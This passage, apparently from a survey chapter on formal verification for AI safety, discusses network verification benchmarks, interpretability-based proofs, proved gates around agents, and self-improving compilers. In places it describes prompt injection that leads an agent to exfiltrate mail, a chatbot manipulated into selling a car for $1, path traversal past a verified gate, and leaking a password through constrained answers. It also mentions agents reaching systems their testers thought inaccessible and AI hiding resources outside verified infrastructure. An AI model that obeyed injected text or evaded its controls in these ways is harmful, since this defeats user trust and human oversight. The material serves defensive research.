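| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | rules about the advice in given situations |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | same class throughout a box around paraphrases |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | local robustness |
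| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | local robustness |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | local robustness |

Other properties limit a network's prediction error, or require that a larger input never produce a smaller output. The properties in the first two rows come closest to the specifications of ordinary programs, because they describe what the network should do. They can be written down because the networks have few inputs and those inputs have a physical meaning, such as the position of another aircraft.

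The largest parameter counts are a misleading measure of progress. One benchmark has networks with 67 million parameters, but only two inputs vary. In another, a robot's camera can move by only a hundredth of a millimetre. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Their designers had also simplified these transformers to make verification easier. Large language models are transformers too, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

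Within these limits the tools work well. The winner of both editions, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 544, partly because it had results for fewer benchmarks. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108 tasks. These scores don't predict success on an arbitrary network, because benchmark proposers often leave out tasks that are too easy, and choose networks trained to be easy to verify.

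Such training makes more proofs succeed but usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, the better of two networks classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% were both correct and robust. With ε = 8/255, these figures fell to 57.19% and 35.49%. Even with 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks across six networks.

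The verifiers are part of the trusted base. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. α,β-CROWN did so once. The organizers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the right answer is known in advance, so one benchmark includes known counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

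Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round each result, which causes a problem like the one in Bentley's binary search. In 2025, the organizers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026, they evaluated every counterexample with fixed software and put those that failed by at most 0.0001 in a separate category. This makes the scoring consistent, but a network may still behave differently on other hardware.

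### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Local robustness is a weak measure of how well a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. This task has an exact specification and only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of them.

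*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned. These networks have a single *attention head*, a component that sets the weight of each number in the sequence. Gross and colleagues found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and then mostly copies whichever number received the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input (42, 41, 41, 41), the 42 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or just over half, of the total weight.

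The proofs have two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. A record of that calculation for one particular network then gives the bound. Since the record is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of calculation:

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved |
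|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's parts separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and shows that these cover the rest. It is about four million times shorter than trying every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third proof is shorter still, but its bound is much weaker. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that explanations closer to its real mechanism led to better bounds.

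The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof that can't establish independence must allow for a total of 1. Interval bounds fail for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of unexplained errors a key challenge. In one pair of proofs of similar length, treating these errors more crudely reduced the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

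*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. A better explanation yields a shorter proof and a tighter bound. The paper lists work by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025) as part of the same method. Judging explanations seems a more realistic use for now than certifying a deployed model. An accuracy bound is also the wrong kind of guarantee against an adversary, who would look for the inputs the model gets wrong. A proof of 99.9% accuracy would still allow errors on almost 17,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

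### "This language model will not deceive"

Two obstacles separate these results from a proof that a language model won't deceive anyone, and more computing power would remove only one of them.

The claim that a model never outputs a certain 20-character password, whatever the prompt, has a perfect specification and lacks only a proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test one by one. Interval bounds would become too loose to be useful within a few layers, and writing an answer takes many runs of the network, each of which depends on the previous output. Better bounds, faster computers or a network designed for verification could help.

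To prove that the model never deceives, a developer would need a rule that decides which answers are deceptive, even if they had unlimited computing power and could inspect the answer to every prompt. "The model never states a falsehood" forbids honest mistakes and fiction, but it allows the model to mislead with carefully chosen truths. "The model never states what it believes to be false" is closer to what people mean, but it requires a definition of belief in terms of the network's internal numbers.

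Interpretability might supply part of that definition, for example by finding a pattern of activity that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. The specification could then require the model's statements to agree with the pattern. However, if the model also stored the relevant information elsewhere, the proof could succeed while the model deceived people. The trusted base would then include the claim that the pattern represents belief, which is an empirical claim that no proof assistant can check.

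The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP show that a proof about numbers can fall well short of a claim about language. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for a set of paraphrases. If a new phrasing of the question falls outside the box, the proof does not cover the classifier's answer.

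### Turning networks into code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose running ordinary software instead of the neural network. They expect that powerful systems with proofs generally won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights in many small steps. But once a network has discovered an algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. An AI system could write that software directly, or a second AI system could extract the algorithm by studying the network. Either system would also produce a proof that the code meets its specification.

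Finding the largest of four numbers illustrates the appeal of this idea. Proving much about the trained transformer took trillions of operations or a detailed study of its internals. A program of a few lines does the same job, is right for all inputs instead of 99.92% of them, and is easy to prove correct. The proof compares the program with the specification, so nobody has to show that the program matches the network. This avoids the accumulated errors that made the short proofs weak.

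But this example had a specification before anyone trained the network. Recognizing cats and holding a conversation have no such specification, so a proof could show only that the extracted program behaves like the network, including its mistakes. The program might also be as hard to understand as the weights if the network relies on millions of small regularities instead of a compact algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro point to rapid progress in interpretability, but they concede that a system might need human-level intelligence before it could turn all its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think a safety method that works only at that stage would come too late.

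They also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This is true in principle for a machine with finitely many states. However, every proof that a network is safe may be far too long to write down, so the lack of a usable proof doesn't show that the network is unsafe.

Translation could therefore help a great deal with the lack of computing power, but much less with the lack of a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with help from AI, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Such requirements concern ordinary software or the actions a system may take, and a developer can enforce many of them with checks around the network, without verifying the network itself.

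## Proofs about what an agent may do

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. Nobody can prove that the language model behind the agent will carry out the request properly. But the model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into an operation on the disk. A developer can verify this software, or make it require a proof before it acts.

### From request to deletion

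In *Guardians of the Agents*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer considers a request to an agent that has a file-deletion tool, `delete_file`. The tool accepts patterns such as `*.txt`, which matches every file whose name ends in ".txt". The agent must write its whole plan before any tool runs. The model may propose `delete_file("*.txt")` because one call is shorter than two.

A checker then compares the plan with a specification of the request. If the specification says only that foo.txt and bar.txt must be gone afterwards, the plan passes, even though it would also delete thesis.txt. Meijer's remedy is a *frame condition*, which states what has to stay the same:

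```
delete_file(p):   every file that matches p is gone
                  every other file is still there

the request:      foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
                  every other file is still there
```

Meijer prints the frame condition only for the tool, but the request needs one too, or `*.txt` would still pass. The tool's own frame condition serves a different purpose. Without it, even the right plan would fail, because as far as the checker knows, deleting foo.txt might also delete thesis.txt. In a folder with these three files, the possible plans fare as follows:

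| Plan | Files left | Both files gone | Others kept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete `*.txt` | none | yes | no | refuse |
| delete foo.txt | bar.txt, thesis.txt | no | yes | refuse |
| delete foo.txt, then bar.txt | thesis.txt | yes | yes | run |

The checker doesn't look inside the folder and needs a proof that covers every possible set of files, so it refuses `*.txt` even if the folder contains only foo.txt and bar.txt. The model can then propose another plan. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) argues that a wrong refusal does little harm because plans are easy to regenerate, whereas an unsafe action can do serious harm.

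This check establishes only that the plan does what the user asked. If the user asks the agent to delete the company's payroll, a correct plan deletes the payroll. Preventing this requires a safety policy that applies to every request, such as one that lets the agent delete files only in the user's own project folder. Somebody can write that policy once and review it carefully, but each request needs a new specification. Meijer proposes that software translate the user's English into logic. The translator then belongs to the trusted base, because if it mistranslates a request as "delete all text files", the checker will approve a plan that deletes `*.txt`.

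### A proof for every dangerous call

An agent may also propose code. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) adapts proof-carrying code to code completion, in which a programmer describes a function and a language model writes it. The company that runs the model produces the proof, and the programmer's computer checks it.

Programmers choose safety properties from a list, such as "no access to sensitive files", and can reuse the choice for every completion, so they don't have to specify each function. The generated code can affect the outside world only through seven file operations, including Read, Write and Join, which attaches a file name to a folder. Each safety property becomes a precondition of these operations, and Dafny rejects any call that might violate one. It checks each call separately, so it can check a function that is still incomplete.

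In their case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that attaches a file name to the folder /home/user/documents/. Its ordinary Python version simply joined the two. An attacker could therefore supply the name `../../../etc/passwd`, in which each `..` means "go up one folder", and reach the system file /etc/passwd. This attack is known as *path traversal*. When GPT-4 had the preconditions in its prompt and wrote in Dafny, its first attempt passed the verifier. The query used about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents. In simplified notation, the function is:

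```
method CreateFullPath(filename)
    requires filename is valid, not empty and not too long
    requires filename contains no dangerous pattern such as ".."
{
    fullPath := Join("/home/user/documents/", filename)
}
```

The function never tests the file name. Its precondition makes the caller responsible for ensuring that the name is harmless. If the caller is also written in Dafny, the verifier requires a proof of this. But if a Python web server passes on whatever a visitor types, nothing enforces the precondition and the attack works as before. Some program at the boundary of the verified code has to test each name as it arrives.

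Kamran and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand and report only this one function, so their study shows that the scheme can work but not how often it does. They also describe a completion by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that should have returned a user's public key but returned the private key. The rule against path traversal would not have caught this, because the path to the private key contains no `..`. A rule against reading sensitive files would have caught it if somebody had listed the key file as sensitive.

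### Plans as programs

Meijer worries most about *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. Suppose an agent summarizes a user's email, and one message tells it to send the summary to an outside address without telling the user. An agent that chooses its next step after reading the mail may obey. If the agent has to finish its plan before reading the mail, the message can still distort the summary, but it can't add a tool call.

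Malicious instructions can also reach the planner earlier, through a tool's description or the request itself. Meijer therefore adds a rule that mail from the user's inbox must never reach the body of a message sent outside the company. A checker can enforce this because the plan shows where each result goes.

Meijer's 2026 talk treats the rules and the plan as two tables of possible outcomes. One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. Suppose the dealer's rules set a floor price of $30,000. A plan that accepts whatever the customer offers includes the outcome "offer $1, sold", which is not in the rules' table. An SMT solver searches for such an outcome, and the plan passes only if there is none. Meijer deliberately uses a simple logic in which the solver works automatically, so nobody has to write a proof, but the recipient has to trust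 the solver.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk, includes a small planning language in Lean. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The rules for proving that a plan deletes nothing cover only the first two instructions, so no plan that removes a file can have such a proof. For a read, the proof must cover every text the file might contain, so a malicious file can't cause the plan to delete anything. The proof doesn't restrict which files the plan reads, and it assumes that the program executing the plan doesn't delete files itself.

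Meijer began the talk with a file he had lost to Claude Code, a coding agent. His slide shows that a command had blanked the file. The small Lean language can't express such a command because it has no instruction for writing. If it had one, a plan could pass the check against deletion and still empty a file.

None of these sources reports how well the agents perform under such rules, and Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how planning first affects an agent's usefulness. The main difficulty is that most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that guarantees the safety of such improvised plans before they run.

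Branches in a plan help when its designer can foresee the possible results. In *Soteria* (2026), a plan is a graph in which conditions on earlier results decide which tool the agent may call next. For the request "Cancel reservation RES123", the policy requires the agent to verify first that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. A plan that omits this step fails verification before any tool runs, and the planner has to repair it. *Agentproof* (2026) describes similar checks for workflows that developers design in advance. Dead ends and missing steps for human approval were common in its 18 examples, though the researchers had selected these examples. Checking took less than a second, even for graphs with 5,000 nodes.

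An agent looking for a bug in a program can't list all its branches in advance, so its gate has to allow or block each action as it comes.

### A proved gate around an unproved model

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified such a gate in Dafny. It belongs to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal *agentic framework*, which is the software that passes a model's chosen actions on to tools. They believe that nobody had proved an agentic framework correct in this way before. The model can choose among four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules:

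- The agent may read only files in its workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may take no more than a fixed number of steps.

In the Dafny program, the model is a procedure without a body. Dafny can use only the type of the procedure's output, so its proof must cover every action that the type permits.

The theorem describes each step by four things: the framework's state s, the action a that the model chooses, the event e that results, and the next state s′. An event is something that happens at the boundary with the outside world, such as a file read or a tool call. A refused action leads to an event with no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step. Moon and Varshney compare a simple description of the framework, M, with a detailed one, I, and assume the following:

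1. Every step of M obeys M's policy, whatever sequence of actions the model chooses.
2. M and I start in matching states. Whenever I takes a step from a matching state, M can take a step with the same action that leads to a matching event and a matching state. If M's step obeys M's policy, then I's step obeys I's policy.

The conclusion is:

```
for every way of choosing actions, and for every step i:
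    Π_I( sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁ )
```

The proof is by induction on the steps of I. M and I start in matching states. If their states match before a step of I, the second assumption means that M can take a step with the same action, after which the states match again. M's step obeys the policy by the first assumption, so I's step does too. Dafny checked this argument and also checked that both assumptions hold for PocketFlow.

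The theorem represents the model only as a sequence of actions, and the proof covers every possible sequence. The guarantee therefore holds however capable the model is, and even if it is trying to deceive its users or has been compromised by a prompt injection. *Lean4Agent* (2026), by contrast, describes proofs about workflows that assume each model step satisfies its contract. This assumption lets the proofs cover the content of the model's work, but their conclusions hold only if the model does what its contract says.

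With /work as the workspace, PocketFlow's policy treats these actions as follows:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| read /work/notes.txt | allowed |
| read /etc/passwd | refused |
| delete `*.txt`, with delete_file not on the approved list | refused |
| delete `*.txt`, with delete_file on the approved list | allowed |
| read /work/../etc/passwd | allowed |

The fourth action passes because the policy checks which tool the agent calls but not what it asks the tool to do. The last one passes because the rule only requires the path to begin with the workspace's name. Unless some other code resolves the `..` first, the agent can use path traversal, an attack that Kamran and colleagues had ruled out. A stricter policy could fix both problems, since the theorem allows a policy to depend on an action's details. But the current proof would not prevent an agent with permission to delete files from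 deleting thesis.txt.

The detailed description I is still a mathematical model, and the framework runs as Python code that Dafny's compiler generates. The trusted base therefore includes that compiler, the policy and the code that turns the language model's text into an action. It also includes the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the gate, which Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*.

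AI systems wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents. To discourage specifications that merely describe the code, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety properties. They then repeated both runs without this precaution. All four runs passed every check, including one for vacuous specifications. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's workflow.

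One of the four specifications was still partly vacuous. The second agent reads documents from an approved list, but the specification template had a field only for tool calls. The model that could see the code left this field empty, so Dafny proved that every tool call in an empty list was approved. Nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent read. The model that couldn't see the code treated reading a document as a tool call, which produced a rule that wasn't vacuous.

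### Proofs attached to answers

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes *proof-carrying output*, in which proofs are attached to an AI system's answers. An authority publishes a condition φ that connects signed inputs x with an answer y, and the answer complies if φ(x, y) = 1. Suppose a tax office charges 20% of income above $10,000. For a signed income statement of $40,000, an answer of $6,000 complies and an answer of $5,000 doesn't.

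For a rule this simple, the recipient could calculate the tax directly. The proposal's main contribution is a record. Before acting on an answer, the recipient commits the question, the specification, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker to a ledger that allows entries to be added but not removed. The cryptographic commitment keeps the proof secret until an audit and prevents anyone from changing it. Nobody can later deny which answer they relied on, and if someone finds an error in the checker, the auditors know which decisions to check again.

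The ledger can't undo a bad decision. Avni and colleagues also exclude three things from the guarantee: whether the inputs are genuine, whether the specification is right, and anything the answer says in ordinary prose. For example, if the income statement is forged, the proof will still support the wrong tax bill.

### Harm that passes the gate

A policy that approves actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, an agent that may read the user's mail and send messages can leak the mail, although each action is often harmless by itself. PocketFlow's theorem allows a better policy, because Π may depend on the state, and the state can record what the agent has read. The policy might let an agent that has read private mail write only to addresses inside the company. However, the gate can't detect what information the model took from the mail, so it would also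 block a harmless invitation to an outside guest. Meijer's method can distinguish the invitation from a leak, but only if the agent plans its messages in advance.

Two agents with separate gates can leak data even if each obeys its own policy at every step. For example, one agent reads the mail and saves a summary in a shared folder, and the other, which has never touched the mail, sends the summary to an outsider. Only a policy that covers both agents could prevent this leak. The policy's author also has to foresee the dangerous combination of actions, and nobody can write a rule against a series of ordinary database queries that triggers an undiscovered bug in the server.

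Harmful text is even harder to rule out. A gate can confirm that an email goes to a colleague, but the email may still contain a threat or a persuasive lie. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason. A commenter on the Alignment Forum asks how anyone could specify that an AI system won't exploit human psychology, and no published specification does so. Text can also lead to harmful actions later, for example if the agent saves a script that deletes files and the user runs it.

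Restricting an agent's answers to "approve", "reject" or "ask a person" leaves it little room for persuasion, but it can still leak information. With three options each, 24 answers can distinguish 282 billion cases, more than enough to identify a password of eight lowercase letters. An accomplice who can choose the questions, or rely on the agent being asked many of them, would soon learn the password.

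Effects outside the modelled boundary are the most serious problem in practice, because the theorem assumes that there are none. If the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, a single permitted action can do almost anything, as Moon and Varshney point out. Coding agents usually need such a tool. A sandbox can limit what the commands do, but the sandbox depends on the operating system. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had let programs gain extra privileges on Linux for nearly a decade. Several times in 2026, agents under test reached external systems that their testers had assumed were inaccessible. A proof that relied on the same assumption would not have stopped them.

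### From files to laboratories

Tegmark and Omohundro want physical machines to require proofs as well. Their *provable contracts* are rules enforced by secure hardware, which acts only after checking a proof that the rules permit the action. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design system, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past all three.

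It is clear what it means for the file foo.txt to be gone, but to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone first has to describe mathematically what it could do to people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for this. A world model describes what the AI system's actions could cause, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the actions against both.

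Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical reactor, and the specification says that the temperature must never exceed 50 °C. According to the world model, the temperature rises by between 0 and 3 degrees for each minute that the heater is on. The thermometer reads 40 °C and may be wrong by one degree:

| Proposed action | Highest possible temperature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| heat for 3 minutes | 41 + 9 = 50 °C | run |
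| heat for 4 minutes | 41 + 12 = 53 °C | refuse |

If the reactor really warms by only one degree a minute, the second refusal was unnecessary. The model can be inexact without breaking the guarantee, but it must be a *sound overapproximation*, which means that it allows for whatever really happens. The specification can also set a probability limit, such as at most a 1% chance of exceeding 50 °C.

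By early 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding a range of projects on the approach under the name Safeguarded AI. Advocates regarded these projects as a test of ideas that nobody had yet demonstrated convincingly.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson criticizes both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Omohundro has also replied to Dickson.

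Dickson's premise is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers formally verified the design of the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but no proof covered the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

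Ammann concedes that the guarantees apply only to a model and that no model is perfect, but she replies that a bound can be true without being exact, as with the reactor. Omohundro adds that physicists know the basic laws governing everyday matter and that engineers have formal models and design rules for many kinds of machine. This is a good reply for reactors and bridges, where people can measure the quantities that matter and leave a safety margin.

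It is a much weaker reply to Dickson's next premise, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proof that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

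Ammann answers that a model can often ignore the details. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, but approximating it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. A safety guarantee needs a certified limit on the model's error, and she acknowledges that this model has none.

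It is hard to write a model of DNA that is both sound and useful. A model that classified every sequence as possibly deadly would be sound and easy to write, but the verifier would then reject every sequence. A commenter on LessWrong calls the claim that a sound and useful model is feasible "risible". That is too harsh for reactors but hard to dispute for viruses, for which nobody has produced such a model.

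Dickson's third premise is that a prediction needs detailed data about starting conditions. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. In the reactor, a thermometer error of one degree adds only one degree to the final bound. But if an error doubled every minute, one degree would become 1,024 degrees after ten minutes, and the bound would be useless.

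Guarantees may therefore hold only for short periods, and Ammann accepts that nobody knows how long they can be. She suggests verifying a short stretch at a time, with a simple backup controller that takes over if the next stretch fails the check. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety. A monitor could also switch to the backup if the temperature rose faster than the model allows. This works for a heater, which the backup can turn off, but it doesn't help once somebody has released a virus or sent a persuasive lie.

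Monitoring is useful even to someone who has a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor can detect when the model is wrong. The commenter on LessWrong likes monitoring but disagrees on this point, calling it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI systems will help. Dickson concedes that they are likely to get better at finding proofs, but he expects them to be little help with the harder work of building models and writing specifications until it is too late. Ammann expects AI to speed up model building too, though she accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much and how soon. AI provers have improved since then, but this fits either view because provers are given the model and the specification.

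Finally, Dickson doubts that outsiders could easily check such proofs. A valid proof about a DNA synthesizer doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden back door or manufacturing fault. Users of an online chatbot have even less chance of knowing which system is answering them. Ammann lists independent auditing as an advantage of the approach. Outsiders can check the proof and the model, but they also need evidence about the machine itself.

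The dispute is partly about what the advocates have promised. Dickson says the advocates hope for failure rates of 0% in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that this misrepresents *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who present proofs as the way to be sure that an AI system never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

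The critics support some uses of formal verification. Dickson values it for the software in spacecraft and cars, and says that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable aim for AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann, who defends the approach, claims only that it deserves serious investment. She doesn't expect it to solve every risk from AI, and she admits that today's verified systems take a great deal of labour to build and are simpler than the ones it would need to cover.

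Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. He says his aim is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI systems run on, against attacks by AI. He also concedes that an AI system could hide and gather resources outside the verified infrastructure, where none of its gates would apply, and calls this problem "potentially huge".

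## Proofs that a successor keeps its predecessor's guarantees

A gate protects people only while it stays in place, and an agent that can write software might replace its own gate or build a new agent without one. If a system is going to change a thousand times and design many of the changes itself, its developers need a guarantee that holds after every change. They could verify each version from scratch, but they would prefer one argument that covers all future versions, and such an argument exists for compilers.

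### A compiler that improves itself

Chlipala, in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, proposes compilers as a test case for self-improving AI. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code if its developers wrote it in the language that it translates. The new version may run faster or use less memory. The theorem that every version must preserve is:

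```
for every program P and every input x:
    compile(P), run on x, gives the same output as P, run on x
```

Let C be the compiler's source code. Suppose somebody has proved that C describes a correct compiler and that a first executable version, V0, behaves as C describes. Running V0 on C produces V1, running V1 on C produces V2, and so on. All of these versions are correct, by induction:

1. V0 is correct by the original proof.
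2. If one version is correct, the next version behaves as C describes, because a correct compiler preserves behaviour. C describes a correct compiler, so the next version is correct too.

These proofs cover every version of the agent, and nobody has to read any machine code. The specification and the proof checker stay the same from one version to the next.

If C never changes, the improvement can stop very early. V1 and V2 are both translations of C, so they are identical if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. To go further, engineers can improve C, which requires a proof about the new source code. Alternatively, the compiler can search through many possible translations within a time limit. A faster version then has time to examine more candidates and may find a still faster version of itself. Chlipala wants researchers to build a verified compiler that searches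 like this on many processors at once. Existing verified compilers search much less, and few can compile themselves. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, can compile itself, but CompCert can't, because it translates the C language and is written in Rocq's own language.

### Thompson's attack

The induction depends on V0, the version that somebody has to trust first. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a bad first version can corrupt all later ones without leaving a trace in the source code.

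He began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add this notation to a compiler, someone first writes the number 11 into its source code and compiles it. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new executable already translates `\v` to 11. The source code no longer contains the number, but every later version of the compiler still handles `\v` correctly.

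A back door can persist in the same way. Thompson's altered compiler recognized two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password known to him. When it compiled the compiler, it added both alterations again. This second alteration has to reproduce its own text, which a program can do, as Thompson knew from a popular exercise at college. Once he had an altered executable, he could restore the original source code:

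| Step | Compiler's source | Compiler's executable | Login program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | clean | clean | safe |
| Thompson alters the source and compiles it | altered | altered | back door |
| He restores the source | clean | altered | back door |
| Others recompile the clean source | clean | altered | back door |

In the last two rows, somebody could write a valid proof that the source code describes a correct compiler, and the back door would still be there. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

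The compiler theorem rules out this attack if it covers the executable. The login program's source code rejects a wrong password but the altered translation accepts one, so the altered compiler doesn't preserve behaviour. CakeML's developers obtained their first executable by running the compiler inside a proof assistant, which gave them a theorem about the machine code. An attacker would then have to hide the back door in something the theorem relies on, such as the processor or the proof checker. Thompson warned that such bugs get harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-made one in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to find.

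### What the compiler theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't require V1 to be faster than V0, and it doesn't rule out leaks. Suppose a company runs the compiler as a service for many customers who want to keep their source code secret. Most programs have many correct translations, and the theorem lets the compiler choose any of them. A hostile version could make that choice depend on another customer's code, much as the memory allocator described earlier revealed a secret bit through its choice of address. It could also leak information through how long it takes or when it writes to memory it shares with a spy's program.

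A self-improving compiler needs freedom to invent optimizations, so Chlipala can't forbid all choice. He suggests defining a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of them safe, and letting the system pick one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". For timing leaks, he and his colleagues have proved that a compiler can work this way. He also imagines a menu of designs for future factories, all of which "somehow" respect human rights. Most of the difficulty is that somebody would first have to define respect for human rights precisely enough to check it.

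Keeping the specification and the checker unchanged also preserves any mistakes in them. A system that had adopted Lean's kernel in early July 2026 and never replaced it would still accept the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture. If one version of the compiler exploited that error to pass with an invalid proof, the induction would fail for every later version. Developers would have to repair the checker, and no proof in the original chain could show whether the repaired one was trustworthy.

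### An agent that must approve its successor

The people who run the compiler decide which versions to trust, but an agent that builds its own replacement has to make that decision itself. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system that could improve itself would probably fear a more capable successor, for much the same reasons that people do. He allows that some systems might not notice the risk, and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve themselves safely. A proof that the successor keeps its predecessor's guarantees would be one way to make self-improvement safe.

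In the chemical reactor from the previous section, the temperature after n minutes of heating is at most 41 + 3n degrees, so heating is safe if 41 + 3n ≤ 50. An agent, A1, turns on the heater only after finding a proof in a logical system T that doing so is safe. A1 is considering a successor, A2, that follows the same rule and uses the same system T, but is better at finding proofs. There is no limit on how long A2 may search.

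A1 should have no trouble approving A2, because both follow the same rule. Writing □p for "T proves p", A1 needs the following argument:

```
A2 heats for n minutes   ⇒   □ safe(n)       from A2's program
□ safe(n)                ⇒   safe(n)         proofs in T are right
-------------------------------------------------------------
A2 heats for n minutes   ⇒   safe(n)
```

A1 can prove the first line by examining A2's program. The second line looks even more obvious, but A1 has to prove it in T.

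### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that severely limits when a system can prove such a line. In words, if a system proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p. In symbols:

```
if T proves  (□p ⇒ p),  then T proves  p
```

The theorem applies to any system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Its proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then p". Mathematicians construct such sentences with much the same trick as a program that prints its own text. Suppose T proves □p ⇒ p. Then each of these steps is also a valid step in T:

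1. Assume that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then p" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
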